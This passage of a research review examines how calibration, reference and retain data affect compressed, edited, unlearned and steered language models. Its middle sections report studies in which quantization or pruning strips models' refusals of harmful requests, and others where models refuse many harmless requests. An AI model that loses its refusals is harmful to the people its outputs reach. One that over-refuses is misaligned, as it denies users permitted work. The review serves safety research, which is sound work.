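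The same rule would account for much of the disagreement in this section. Calibrating in the target language improves perplexity most when the method fits its weights closely to the sample, as SparseGPT and GPTQ do. It improves task scores mainly when compression has badly damaged that language, as with Lithuanian after expert pruning. A large model at four bits loses little in Norwegian, so no calibration text could restore much. For GPTQ, a balanced multilingual sample that includes English is the safest choice on present evidence, and Chimoto and colleagues also recommend a balanced mix. With AWQ or an importance matrix at four bits, the choice of language will seldom make a noticeable difference on a benchmark.

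Users may notice differences that benchmarks miss. Borgersen and Goodwin cite earlier work by Marchisio and colleagues on quantization in general, in which automatic tests in other languages usually showed losses below 3% while human judges reported an average drop of 13.1%. Borgersen and Goodwin concede that calibrating on Norwegian might still make a model's Norwegian more natural, which their tests couldn't detect. The improvements in perplexity support this possibility, because Kurz and colleagues believe language matching protects fluency. Testing it would require native speakers to compare longer pieces of writing from copies of a model that differ only in the language of the calibration text.

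## Do refusal, truthfulness and fairness survive compression?

Refusal, truthfulness and fairness do not reliably survive compression. Compressed models sometimes refuse far fewer harmful requests, or give more stereotyped answers, while their ordinary quality scores hardly change. There is much less evidence that a different calibration text would prevent this. In the best test so far, specially chosen text helped four-bit models retain the original models' ability to distinguish questions they could answer from those they could not. None of the studies described here ran the equivalent test for harmful requests or bias.

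Comparing a compressed model with its original shows only whether compression did harm. To show that the calibration text caused the harm, researchers need to compress the same model twice, using the same method and settings but different text.

The calibration text may contribute to the loss of refusals, because the layer-wise error is measured on that text. Web pages and Wikipedia articles contain few harmful requests and hardly any refusals, so errors in weights that matter mainly for refusing will add little to the total. But the same reasoning applied to other languages, where the harm ranged from none to severe.

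### Refusals can fall while quality scores hold

Many developers check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion weights, including the originals, GGUF files at various bit widths, and four-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. In nine versions, quality fell by no more than two points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten. One more version also met the refusal threshold but lost slightly more than two points of quality. Across these ten versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points.

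Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ versions, although the study included only 11 such versions. The worst was the GPTQ version of the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, and the AWQ version of the same model lost 62 points. Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16 points under these two methods. When a second model judged the answers, GGUF files at about four bits or more changed the refusal rate by less than three points, whereas AWQ changed it by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51.

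Kadadekar's results don't show whether the calibration text is to blame. AWQ and GPTQ need it and plain GGUF rounding doesn't, but the methods differ in other ways too, and Kadadekar did not vary the text. One of the quality measures also rose by more than eight points in the two worst versions. Rounding shouldn't improve a model, so either that measure reflects something other than quality or the versions ran under slightly different conditions.

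The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are counted. For one version of Mistral-7B, searching for typical refusal phrases gave a result 65 points away from the judging model's. The overall finding is more reliable than the individual figures, because when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, none of the ten versions changed category.

### Compressing the attention cache

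Refusals can disappear even when no calibration text is involved. As a model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token in an attention cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In long conversations this cache takes up most of the memory, and many operators round its contents while the model runs, without changing the weights.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) took the harmful requests that each of eleven original models refused and measured the share it answered once its KV cache was compressed. At four bits, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B answered 90.3%. Refusal in LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2 held up until two bits, when they answered 58.1% and 91.8%.

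Mistral lost less of its refusal behavior than Qwen, but this is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at six bits, so any quality test would have caught the problem. By contrast, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity got much worse at three bits, but the model answered only 1.7% of the requests it had previously refused.

Xu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to refusal seeming to depend on only a few directions in the activations, while perplexity reflects all of them. If those directions run through channels with small values, a rounding grid shared with much larger channels is too coarse to preserve them. Giving each group of 64 channels its own grid, or keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision, restored up to 97% of the lost refusals. The right remedy varied by model, and a few dozen test prompts were enough to choose it.

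Counting lost refusals doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. This over-refusal is a problem in itself, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. With a two-bit cache, Yi-9B lost the ability to tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones. It answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

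### Bias after pruning and rounding

In 2019, before today's language models, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning neural networks hurt performance on some examples far more than on others. In 2020, they reported that compression worsened the unequal treatment of underrepresented groups.

Averages can hide changes of this kind. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites a study by Hua, Lotfi and Chen of 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased. The average bias score moved by less than 2% because flips in opposite directions cancelled out. The original model's low-confidence answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its high-confidence ones.

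Rath and Maliakkal studied pruning. They asked three models 12,148 questions whose context was too vague to determine the answer, such as which of two people, one old and one young, had forgotten something. The options were a stereotyped answer, its opposite, and "can't tell", which is correct. A model that guesses at random will therefore choose the stereotype a third of the time.

These are the shares of stereotyped answers after pruning with Wanda, calibrated on 128 passages of C4:

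| Model | Original | Half the weights removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Pruning half of Mistral's weights increased its stereotyped answers by 83.7% in relative terms but its perplexity by only 3.5%. The pruned model chose the stereotype more than half the time, which is too often for guessing, so this is a real bias that could not be seen in the perplexity score. But the other two models showed no increase at that level of pruning.

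The results at 70% are harder to read as bias. Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Rath and Maliakkal also report that the models now gave a stereotyped answer at least once in five attempts on 47–59% of the questions where they had never given one before. Random guessing would give 87% if the five attempts were independent and 33% if they were always the same, so much of this change may be lost ability rather than new prejudice.

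They suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are most active on ordinary text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. That would make C4 part of the problem. Their results can't confirm this, because they used C4 throughout, and they list the choice of calibration data among the study's limitations. Magnitude pruning, which uses no text, gave mixed results. With half the weights removed, it left Mistral less biased than Wanda did (about 41%) but Phi more biased (about 34%).

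### Choosing text to preserve doubt

Some systems use a model's confidence as well as its answer, for example to pass uncertain cases to a person. Compression can change that confidence without changing the answer. A model that gave two options probabilities of 51% and 49% might give them 95% and 5% after compression, and the system would no longer pass the case to a person.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, ran a controlled swap to see whether calibration text could prevent this. They compressed eight models to four bits with GPTQ and changed only the text. Their method first asks the original model a pool of questions and gives each one a doubt score:

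doubt = 1 − (probability of the top answer − probability of the runner-up)

The 51–49 case scores 0.98 and the 95–5 case scores 0.10. Close calls matter most because a small error can reverse them. The method fills part of the sample with the highest-scoring questions and the rest with ordinary text and randomly chosen questions.

The main test was SQuAD2, a set of questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer. The model had to classify each question as answerable or not. The compressed models agreed with the originals on 74.5% of questions when calibrated on WikiText, and on 85.0% when calibrated on a sample in which three-quarters of the examples were high in doubt.

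Most of that gain doesn't require doubtful questions. Randomly chosen questions gave 82.7%, so simply replacing Wikipedia text with questions accounts for nearly four-fifths of it. The proportion of doubtful examples also had an uneven effect:

| High-doubt examples in the sample | Agreement with the original on SQuAD2 |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| 50% | 81.4% |
| 75% | 85.0% |
| 100% | 80.8% |

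The score rose nearly four points between 50% and 75%, then fell by about four. This looks partly like luck, especially as the 75% mix was the best of many on this test. WikiText's disadvantage is more convincing, because it came last of the twelve samples listed, more than six points behind the next worst.

The same 75% mix did worse on six broad multiple-choice tests, where the compressed models agreed with the originals 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the 50% mix. Models compressed to NF4, a four-bit format that needs no calibration text, agreed 86.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single sample suits every purpose and that developers should choose text for the behaviour they need to preserve.

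Correcting the confidence scores after compression doesn't fully restore the original model's answers. Rescaling all of a model's probabilities together leaves its top answer unchanged, so it can't reverse an answer that compression flipped. More flexible corrections raised accuracy on the multiple-choice tests from 68.3% to about 70%, but most cut agreement with the original from 82.5% to about 77%. That may suit someone who wants correct answers, but not someone who has already tested the original and wants the compressed model to match it.

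These results are the clearest evidence that calibration text can protect something other than a skill. But recognising that a passage doesn't contain an answer is different from declining to help with a crime, and a model may use different weights for each.

### Adding truthful text

Controlled evidence shows that calibration data has at most a small effect on truthfulness. *TruthfulQA* is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* used GPT-4o to expand the questions and correct answers into passages that read like web text. It then pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, calibrating on either 128 passages of C4 or 64 of C4 and 64 of the new ones.

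The original model answered 60.1% of the questions truthfully. The version calibrated on C4 scored 55.1%, and the version calibrated on the mixed sample scored 56.4%, or about ten more questions. The gain was similar across all six combinations of two models and three pruning methods, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the added passages came from the same questions as the test, and the paper doesn't mention holding any out. The mixture also slightly lowered the Wanda-pruned model's scores on all six general tasks tested.

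DoLa, a decoding method that adjusts how the model picks each word, helped more than the new text, raising the C4 version's score from 55.1% to 59.2%.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether a statement was true. They hoped to detect when a model outputs a statement that it represents internally as false. One type of probe was right 90.1% of the time on the original model and 77.8% on the pruned one. Pruning with the mixed sample raised the second figure to 78.4%, but it made two of the other three types slightly worse and left the third almost unchanged. Pruning some layers more lightly than others, with C4 alone, raised the first probe's accuracy to 80.8%, so how the pruning was distributed across layers mattered more here than the calibration text.

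### Deleting the weights behind unsafe answers

None of these studies swapped the calibration text and then counted refusals of harmful requests. The nearest experiment uses text for the opposite purpose, to mark what a model should lose. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, started from the idea that a safety-trained model still contains connections that produce harmful answers. They collected safe and unsafe responses from the model itself, chose 32 varied examples of each, and computed Wanda's score for every weight on both sets. They then compared the two:

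importance for deletion = score on unsafe responses / score on safe responses

A weight that scores 8 on the unsafe responses and 2 on the safe ones has a ratio of 4, so it is a candidate for removal. Ordinary Wanda would keep a weight with such high scores. The pruning is meant to make the model safer rather than smaller. The software prunes one component of the network at a time, recalculates the scores and stops when it has removed 3% of all weights.

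After this treatment, refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. For Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but the model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its general helpfulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of ten. In two larger Mistral models, unsafe answers fell from 24.2% and 15.8% to about 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only eight points in each.

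The comparison is with the unpruned model, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the choice of examples. Removing 3% of the weights using neutral text might also have changed the refusal rate. The pruning method clearly mattered, because when Si and colleagues removed 3% evenly in a single pass, 11.2% of answers were still unsafe and helpfulness fell sharply to 2.70.

### Refusals and retraining data

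Developers who remove whole layers usually retrain the model briefly afterwards. This training data can change the weights much more freely than a calibration sample can, but choosing it involves the same decision about what to protect.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four models with one to two billion weights. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards. The researchers then retrained each model on answers written by its unpruned version, drawn from six pools of examples, one of them about safety.

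Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost seven of its 28 layers to pruning, show how much the retraining mix can matter. One mix drew equally from all six data pools. Another gave more to the skills that pruning had damaged most. A planning program ran short trials and then chose a third mix with nothing from the safety pool. Each retraining run used a million tokens. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other rates and the paper's combined safety score.

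| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Equal shares | About 99% | 59% |
| Shares in proportion to damage | About 68% | 9% |
| No safety examples | 50% | 6% |

Without safety examples in its calibration data, the compressed model refused barely half as many unsafe prompts as the original. When safety examples made up an equal share of the data, it recovered those refusals, but also the original's tendency to refuse harmless prompts, because the original model had written the examples. Neither result is clearly better, because the original was so cautious.

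The planner's safety score did little to discourage this outcome because it averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original scored 73% and the version without safety examples scored 72%, even though that version had lost nearly half the refusals. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety examples, since the planner also changed the shares of the other pools, but it does show that a model can regain many of its skills without regaining its refusals.

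### Changing the objective and keeping the text

Another approach leaves the calibration text alone and changes what the compression method tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, make use of the fact that most open models come in two versions: a pre-trained one, which has only learned to predict text, and a fine-tuned one, which has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their loss compares the compressed model with both:

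loss = D(fine-tuned, compressed) − α × D(pre-trained, compressed)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, and α sets the strength of the second term. Minimising the loss pulls the compressed model towards the fine-tuned version and pushes it away from the pre-trained one. The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the fine-tuned model. The second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two versions, where fine-tuning has presumably had the greatest effect. The method uses this loss to choose how to rescale and rotate the weights and activations before rounding.

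The sample was 128 passages of WikiText-2, the same as for the rival methods. With both weights and activations at four bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe and unsafe behaviour. The best rival method scored 57.5%, and the original model scored 62.6%. The advantage was smaller on LLaMA2-7B (49.7% against 48.9%) and on Qwen2-7B (66.8% against 66.5%).

Wee and colleagues also tested the objective separately, keeping the text and the rest of the method fixed. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, three ordinary losses scored 57.2% to 58.0%. Their own loss scored 58.1% to 60.1% depending on α, with no steady trend, but only 57.0% when its second term covered five tokens instead of 500, and 57.4% with 50 tokens. They adopted the highest-scoring settings, so the true advantage is probably smaller than two points. Still, every setting they tried with 100 tokens or more scored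 above the ordinary losses, sometimes only slightly, which suggests that the objective can make some difference even when the text contains nothing about safety.

It is less clear how much of the behaviour the loss preserves is related to safety. On a Wikipedia article, the two versions of a model may differ mainly in style or format, because the text has little to do with harmful requests. A sample containing such requests might show differences in safety better, but Wee and colleagues leave other calibration texts to future work. They criticise an earlier method, Q-resafe, for needing specially prepared data to repair a model after quantization, but they didn't test whether such data would also improve their own loss.

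SafetyBench also measures whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, not whether it refuses to take part. Wee and colleagues did test Qwen2-7B with harmful requests and report that their version resisted them best, but their main measures don't include harmless requests. Pushing a model away from its pre-trained version could make it refuse more harmless requests too, as Si and colleagues' pruning did.

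## What does a factual edit or an unlearning run protect?

A factual edit mainly protects what a model does on the editing method's reference text, usually Wikipedia. After thousands of edits made this way, some models could barely do school maths or write code, and using different reference text prevented much of that loss. Unlearning, which removes knowledge instead of rewriting it, relies on a retain set, the examples the model should stay good at. Researchers have shown that unlearning does damage beyond its target, but they have hardly tested how much the choice of retain set matters.

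### How an edit rewrites a layer

Editing methods break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) treats one weight matrix in a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the set of activations that enters the matrix when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the matrix's output. To change the sport to baseball, the method first searches for a value that makes "baseball" the likely next word. It then changes the matrix so that Jordan's key produces that value.

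Many different alterations would do that. The method looks for the one that disturbs the reference text least, measured by the same layer-wise error that compression methods use. If every key has to yield its new value exactly, the answer is

ΔW = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

- K holds the keys of the edited facts, one per column.
- R holds the gap between the new values and the matrix's present outputs for those keys.
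- C⁻¹, the inverse of the input covariance, steers the change away from inputs that are strongly active on the reference text.
- (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ rescales the change so that it closes the gap exactly.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, the key sets both to 1, and the edit has to raise the output by 1. Adding 0.5 to each weight would work, and so would adding 1 to the second weight alone. If the inputs are uncorrelated on Wikipedia, with C₁₁ = 100 and C₂₂ = 1, the formula adds about 0.01 to the first weight and 0.99 to the second. This causes an error of about 1 on Wikipedia, compared with about 25 for the even split. But if the two values are swapped on maths text, so that C₁₁ = 1 and C₂₂ = 100, the same edit causes an error of about 98 there.

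### Soft and hard protection

MEMIT, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, doesn't insist on the exact new values. It minimises the error on the new facts plus λ times the error on the reference text, which gives

ΔW = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

A larger λ protects the reference text more but weakens each edit. The unit in the example would get 91% of the intended change with λ at 0.1, and 50% with λ at 1. In real models, where the activations have a different scale, a typical λ is 15,000. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several neighbouring layers, so that no single matrix has to change much.

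AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It breaks C into directions, discards those whose strength exceeds a small threshold, and allows edits only along the rest (the null space). If the discarded directions covered everything the model knew, no edit could disturb that knowledge. In practice hardly any direction has a strength of exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01. In the two-input example, a threshold between 1 and 100 would keep the first weight fixed and make the whole change to the second.

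Meng and colleagues regarded pretraining as opaque, so they estimated C from a sample of text. Later studies have usually used about 100,000 samples from Wikipedia. In one recent study, these samples contained 54.8 million tokens, about 200 times as much text as the usual sample for compression. A sample this large should give a precise estimate of C, but only for encyclopedia articles.

### Replacing Wikipedia

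The standard tests of an edited model measure its recall of other facts, so they can't show whether it has lost other kinds of skill. For example, Meng and colleagues added 10,000 facts to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and reported that its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27%.

In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also tested maths and code. They edited OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with thousands of false statements from CounterFact, a standard editing dataset, and compared texts for estimating C.

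OLMo-2's training data is public, so Kwon and colleagues could estimate C from the model's pretraining mix. Before editing, OLMo-2 scored 77.3% on the GSM8K maths problems and 39.0% on the HumanEval programming problems. After 2,000 MEMIT edits with Wikipedia as the reference text, it scored 35.2% and 14.0%. With the pretraining mix, it scored 48.5% and 23.8%. The mix was 95.4% web pages and 0.6% maths, so preserving more maths ability than Wikipedia did apparently didn't require much maths text.

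The gain in code is less convincing. A second sample of Wikipedia, from a different collection, raised the HumanEval score to 23.2%, close to the pretraining mix's 23.8%. HumanEval has only 164 problems and the model tried each one once, so the rise from 14.0% to 23.8% is 16 problems. In maths, the second Wikipedia sample gave just 37.8%, so the kind of text does seem to matter there.

Few developers publish their training data, so Kwon and colleagues propose having the model generate its own reference text. It generates 100,000 short passages, each from one random token, in about two hours. These passages included program code, prose, proofs and several languages. When the model started without a random token, more than half the passages began with the marker that opens an assistant's reply, and many were worked maths problems or refusals.

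The table shows maths scores and edit success, both in per cent, for the two reference texts. Edit success is the share of tokens in the new answers that the edited model predicted correctly.

| Method and model | Maths before editing | Maths, Wikipedia | Maths, self-generated | Edit success, Wikipedia | Edit success, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 3,000 edits, OLMo-2 | 77.3 | 13.3 | 21.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
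| MEMIT, 3,000 edits, Llama-3.1 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| MEMIT, 3,000 edits, Qwen3 | 88.2 | 65.2 | 80.5 | 87.4 | 81.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, OLMo-2 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, Llama-3.1 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 70.8 | 45.9 | 41.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, Qwen3 | 88.2 | 2.6 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 47.4 |

After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, the gap on Qwen3 was still about as wide. The model scored 79.9% in maths with self-generated text and 10.9% with Wikipedia. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell further with Wikipedia (from 73.0% to 53.5%) than with self-generated text (to 67.7%).

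Self-generated text often made the edits less successful, and a method that changes a model less will naturally do less damage. On Qwen3, weaker edits can't fully explain the difference. After 10,000 edits with self-generated text, 47.4% had succeeded (about 4,700 facts) and the model still scored 75.9% in maths. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits with Wikipedia, 80.9% had succeeded (about 4,000 facts), but the maths score was already down to 12.4%. On OLMo-2, part of the gain may come from weaker edits. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, self-generated text raised the maths score by 13 points but lowered edit success from 82.9% to 76.7%.

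Replacing Wikipedia with self-generated text also made the models less accurate on related facts that the edits should have left unchanged, which Kwon and colleagues pass over when they describe their method as preserving editing quality. They tested these facts using AlphaEdit to make 5,000 edits one at a time. The replacement lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 36.9% in Qwen3, from 60.5% to 45.1% in OLMo-2 and from 53.6% to 43.3% in Llama-3.1. The edits also succeeded more often in the first two models, which could have made them affect related facts more, but they succeeded less often in Llama-3.1. Wikipedia is full of such facts, so it isn't surprising that it protects them better.

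The choice of text makes little difference to AlphaEdit on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1. In the table, this could be because fewer than half the edits succeeded. But when AlphaEdit made 5,000 edits one at a time, 72% to 86% of them succeeded in these two models, and the maths scores for the two texts still differed by at most 2.5 points. It is unclear why Qwen3 behaves so differently. Kwon and colleagues chose the strength threshold separately for each model, and perhaps the one for Qwen3 left more of the directions that maths depends on open to editing.

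The effect of the text also depends on the number of edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, self-generated text raised OLMo-2's maths score from 64.2% to 69.7% but lowered its code score from 34.1% to 29.8%. After 5,000, the maths score was 5.1% or lower with every text tested. The choice of text therefore made the most difference at edit counts between these two, when the edits had done serious damage but hadn't yet ruined the model.

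Kwon and colleagues believe self-generated text works because it reflects the model as it is after fine-tuning, which no outside corpus can do. The evidence for this is thin, since after 2,000 edits OLMo-2 scored about the same in maths with the pretraining mix (48.5%) as with self-generated text (48.3%). They acknowledge that a better outside mixture might close part of the gap with Wikipedia, and they leave open whether a model that scores near zero has lost the ability to reason or only the expected answer format.

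### Two ways to do without a corpus

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, blame the use of C itself. They studied edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. The edited models could complete the sentence used for the edit but often failed to give the new fact in answer to a user's question.

Their explanation is that a question produces a slightly different key, and that C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions that are weak on Wikipedia text. In the two-input example, raising the second input by 0.1 changes the edit's effect by 0.099, while raising the first by the same amount changes it by only 0.001. If the edit had ignored C and split the change evenly, raising either input by 0.1 would have changed the effect by 0.05.

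On Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the request shifted the edit's output by 26.1 on average, above the limit of about 23.3 beyond which the model lost the new answer. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which treats all inputs alike, reduced the shift to 17.4, within that limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change reduced the shift from 2.6 to 2.2, still above that model's limit of 1.7, so the explanation fits Llama less well.

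Liu and colleagues argue that dropping C is safe because different subjects have keys that barely overlap. With their full method, which also optimises each edit over several phrasings, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new fact in 86.7% of instruction-style requests, compared with 75.5% for the best rival method. Accuracy on unrelated facts was almost the same (63.3% against 63.8%). With or without C, edits also changed answers about closely related subjects. For example, after an edit stating that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, the model also credited Musk or Tesla with the iPhone 11.

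These tests of protection covered only facts, so they don't show whether a model would keep its maths or coding skills after thousands of edits without C. In the two-input example, the even split causes an error of about 25 on both texts, whereas the edit based on Wikipedia causes about 1 on Wikipedia and 98 on maths. Dropping C removes both the bias towards Wikipedia and the protection that Wikipedia gave. Liu and colleagues could be right about rewording and Kwon and colleagues about lost skills, because they measured different failures.

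*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) also uses protected directions but derives them from the model's weights. The matrix that editors change has more inputs than outputs, so some input directions never affect its output. LOKI confines edits to those directions. It needs no reference text and avoids a step that took Eskandar and colleagues about 56 hours on one graphics processor for Llama-3-8B.

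The reasoning is that training builds up the matrix from the inputs the matrix receives, so it should contain a trace of every direction that training used. Eskandar and colleagues prove that the finished matrix ignores any direction unused in training. To apply this to a finished model, they assume that its activations stayed about the same throughout training, which they admit is a strong assumption.

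Even if the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee protection. Under the theorem, LOKI permits every unused direction, but it may also permit directions that ordinary text uses and the matrix ignores. Changing the weights along those directions would alter the model's output. In two models, LOKI's permitted directions were closer to AlphaEdit's than a random set was, but the two sets were not the same.

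The restriction helps a good deal, at least with facts. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, LOKI scored 0.88 out of 1 on leaving unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 0.49 without the restriction and 0.65 for AlphaEdit. But LOKI also chooses which layers to change for each fact, so the comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't isolate the effect of protecting directions. On a different dataset, with 75 edits to GPT-J, AlphaEdit protected unrelated answers better, scoring 0.97 to LOKI's 0.81. The tests of LOKI stop at 1,000 edits and use only factual datasets, so they don't cover the conditions in which Qwen3 lost its maths ability.

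### Forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning methods try to remove something from a model, such as private data, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The developer supplies a forget set of examples to remove and often a retain set of examples to keep. Most methods then train the model further, so no single matrix like C determines what they protect. A retain set works more directly, because any training step that worsens the model's performance on those examples raises the training error.

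Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the correct next token less likely at each step. In its basic form it uses no retain set, so nothing explicitly limits the damage to other knowledge.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far such damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using one forget set at a time. Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on the remaining topics. The increases followed the same order for both models and all three methods.

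The pattern was weaker on quiz questions about the passages. After gradient ascent on Llama, accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forget set, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics. The last two drops are close, so the same topic may not have been affected much more than other topics. Su and colleagues ran this check for only one model and one method.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

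Damage varied a good deal from one forget set to another, so Su and colleagues tried to predict it without running the unlearning. For each pair of a forget set and a test set, they defined

damage ratio = log(perplexity increase on the test set) / log(perplexity increase on the forget set)

where "increase" means perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means the test set was unharmed, and 1 means it suffered as much as the forget set. The average increases for gradient ascent on Llama would give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

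They described each pair with 80 measurements, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the two sets in a space where similar texts lie close together. They then fitted standard statistical models to the results of past unlearning runs and tested the predictions on topics left out of the fitting. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best model explained 82% of the variation in the damage ratio when each of nine topics was left out in turn, and 71% on a tenth topic held out entirely. Predictions were worst for Negative Preference Optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. The most informative measurement was the distance between the two sets, and damage was greater when they were closer.

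Su and colleagues recommend the predictor mainly for ranking risky combinations, but they report conflicting figures for how well it ranks them. They give a rank correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual damage for gradient ascent, while a separate comparison lists 0.541 for the full predictor on Llama under what they describe as the same test. Even if the lower figure is right, the predictor would still be useful for deciding which combinations to check first.

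The predictor also must be trained on earlier unlearning runs on the same model with the same method, and this one used 90 forget sets. The predictor makes sense for a company that handles many deletion requests, but a developer planning a single run would do better to do the run and measure the damage.

### Damage near the forgotten examples

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) studies image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the deleted examples. The retrained model is the reference for correct forgetting, so any difference from it is an error of the unlearning method.

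In one experiment, researchers deleted half the couch pictures from the training set of a 100-category classifier. After gradient ascent, the classifier's accuracy on all the retained training pictures was 98.6%, close to the retrained model's 99.9%. On the retained couch pictures, it was only 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model. This loss barely lowered the overall accuracy because couch pictures make up such a small part of the data.

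A simplified model may explain why the damage is concentrated there. Dolgova and Stich prove that when gradient ascent is used to delete one example from a linear regression, the extra error on another example grows with the square of the overlap between the two. Among examples of similar size, halving the overlap cuts the extra error to about a quarter.

They also analysed a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. Training a simplified classifier on the complete retain set eventually makes it match the retrained model on every example in that set. The classifier can still be wrong on similar examples outside the retain set, to the extent that they share directions with the forgotten ones. This would be a serious limit for language models, because users' requests are almost never exact copies of retained examples.

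Dolgova and Stich therefore replaced the random labels on the forget set with predictions from a small second classifier, which they trained on retained pictures similar to the deleted ones. When the second classifier learned from the most similar pictures, the main model recognised 53.4% of the deleted couches, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. With randomly chosen pictures, the main model recognised 20.0%, so it forgot too much. Accuracy on new couch pictures was 43.0% with similar pictures and 37.6% with random ones, a smaller difference that could be partly chance. The main model trained on the full retain set in both cases, so this experiment shows the value of choosing good examples for the second classifier, not for the retain set.

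### What is known about the retain set

The only direct evidence about retain sets is therefore a proof for a simplified classifier. Su and colleagues changed the forget set from run to run but didn't compare different retain sets for the same forget set. They link the heavy damage from gradient ascent to its lack of a retain set, but the two gentler methods also forgot much less, raising perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%. Those methods may have done less damage because they changed the model less.

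Su and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding retain examples from the topics their predictor marks as vulnerable. The results on distance make this sensible. By analogy with editing, a retain set made only of encyclopedia articles might leave maths and code unprotected, though this is an inference. A test would need one language model, one forget set, one unlearning method, and several retain sets of equal size drawn from different sources. Researchers would need to compare the resulting models at the same level of forgetting, because a retain set can appear to protect a skill by making the unlearning fail.

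## What does a steering vector learn from its example pairs?

A steering vector captures the average difference between two groups of examples, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. It also captures anything else that separates the groups. Balancing the examples removes some of these accidental differences, but in the main tests, vectors still pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of questions. Vectors made from different examples can also have similar average effects, so the pairs don't fully determine how the model will behave.

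### Subtracting two averages

Steering uses reference data to decide what should change in a model, whereas compression and editing use it to decide what should stay the same. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used steering method, contrastive activation addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Recent work such as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still builds its vectors this way.

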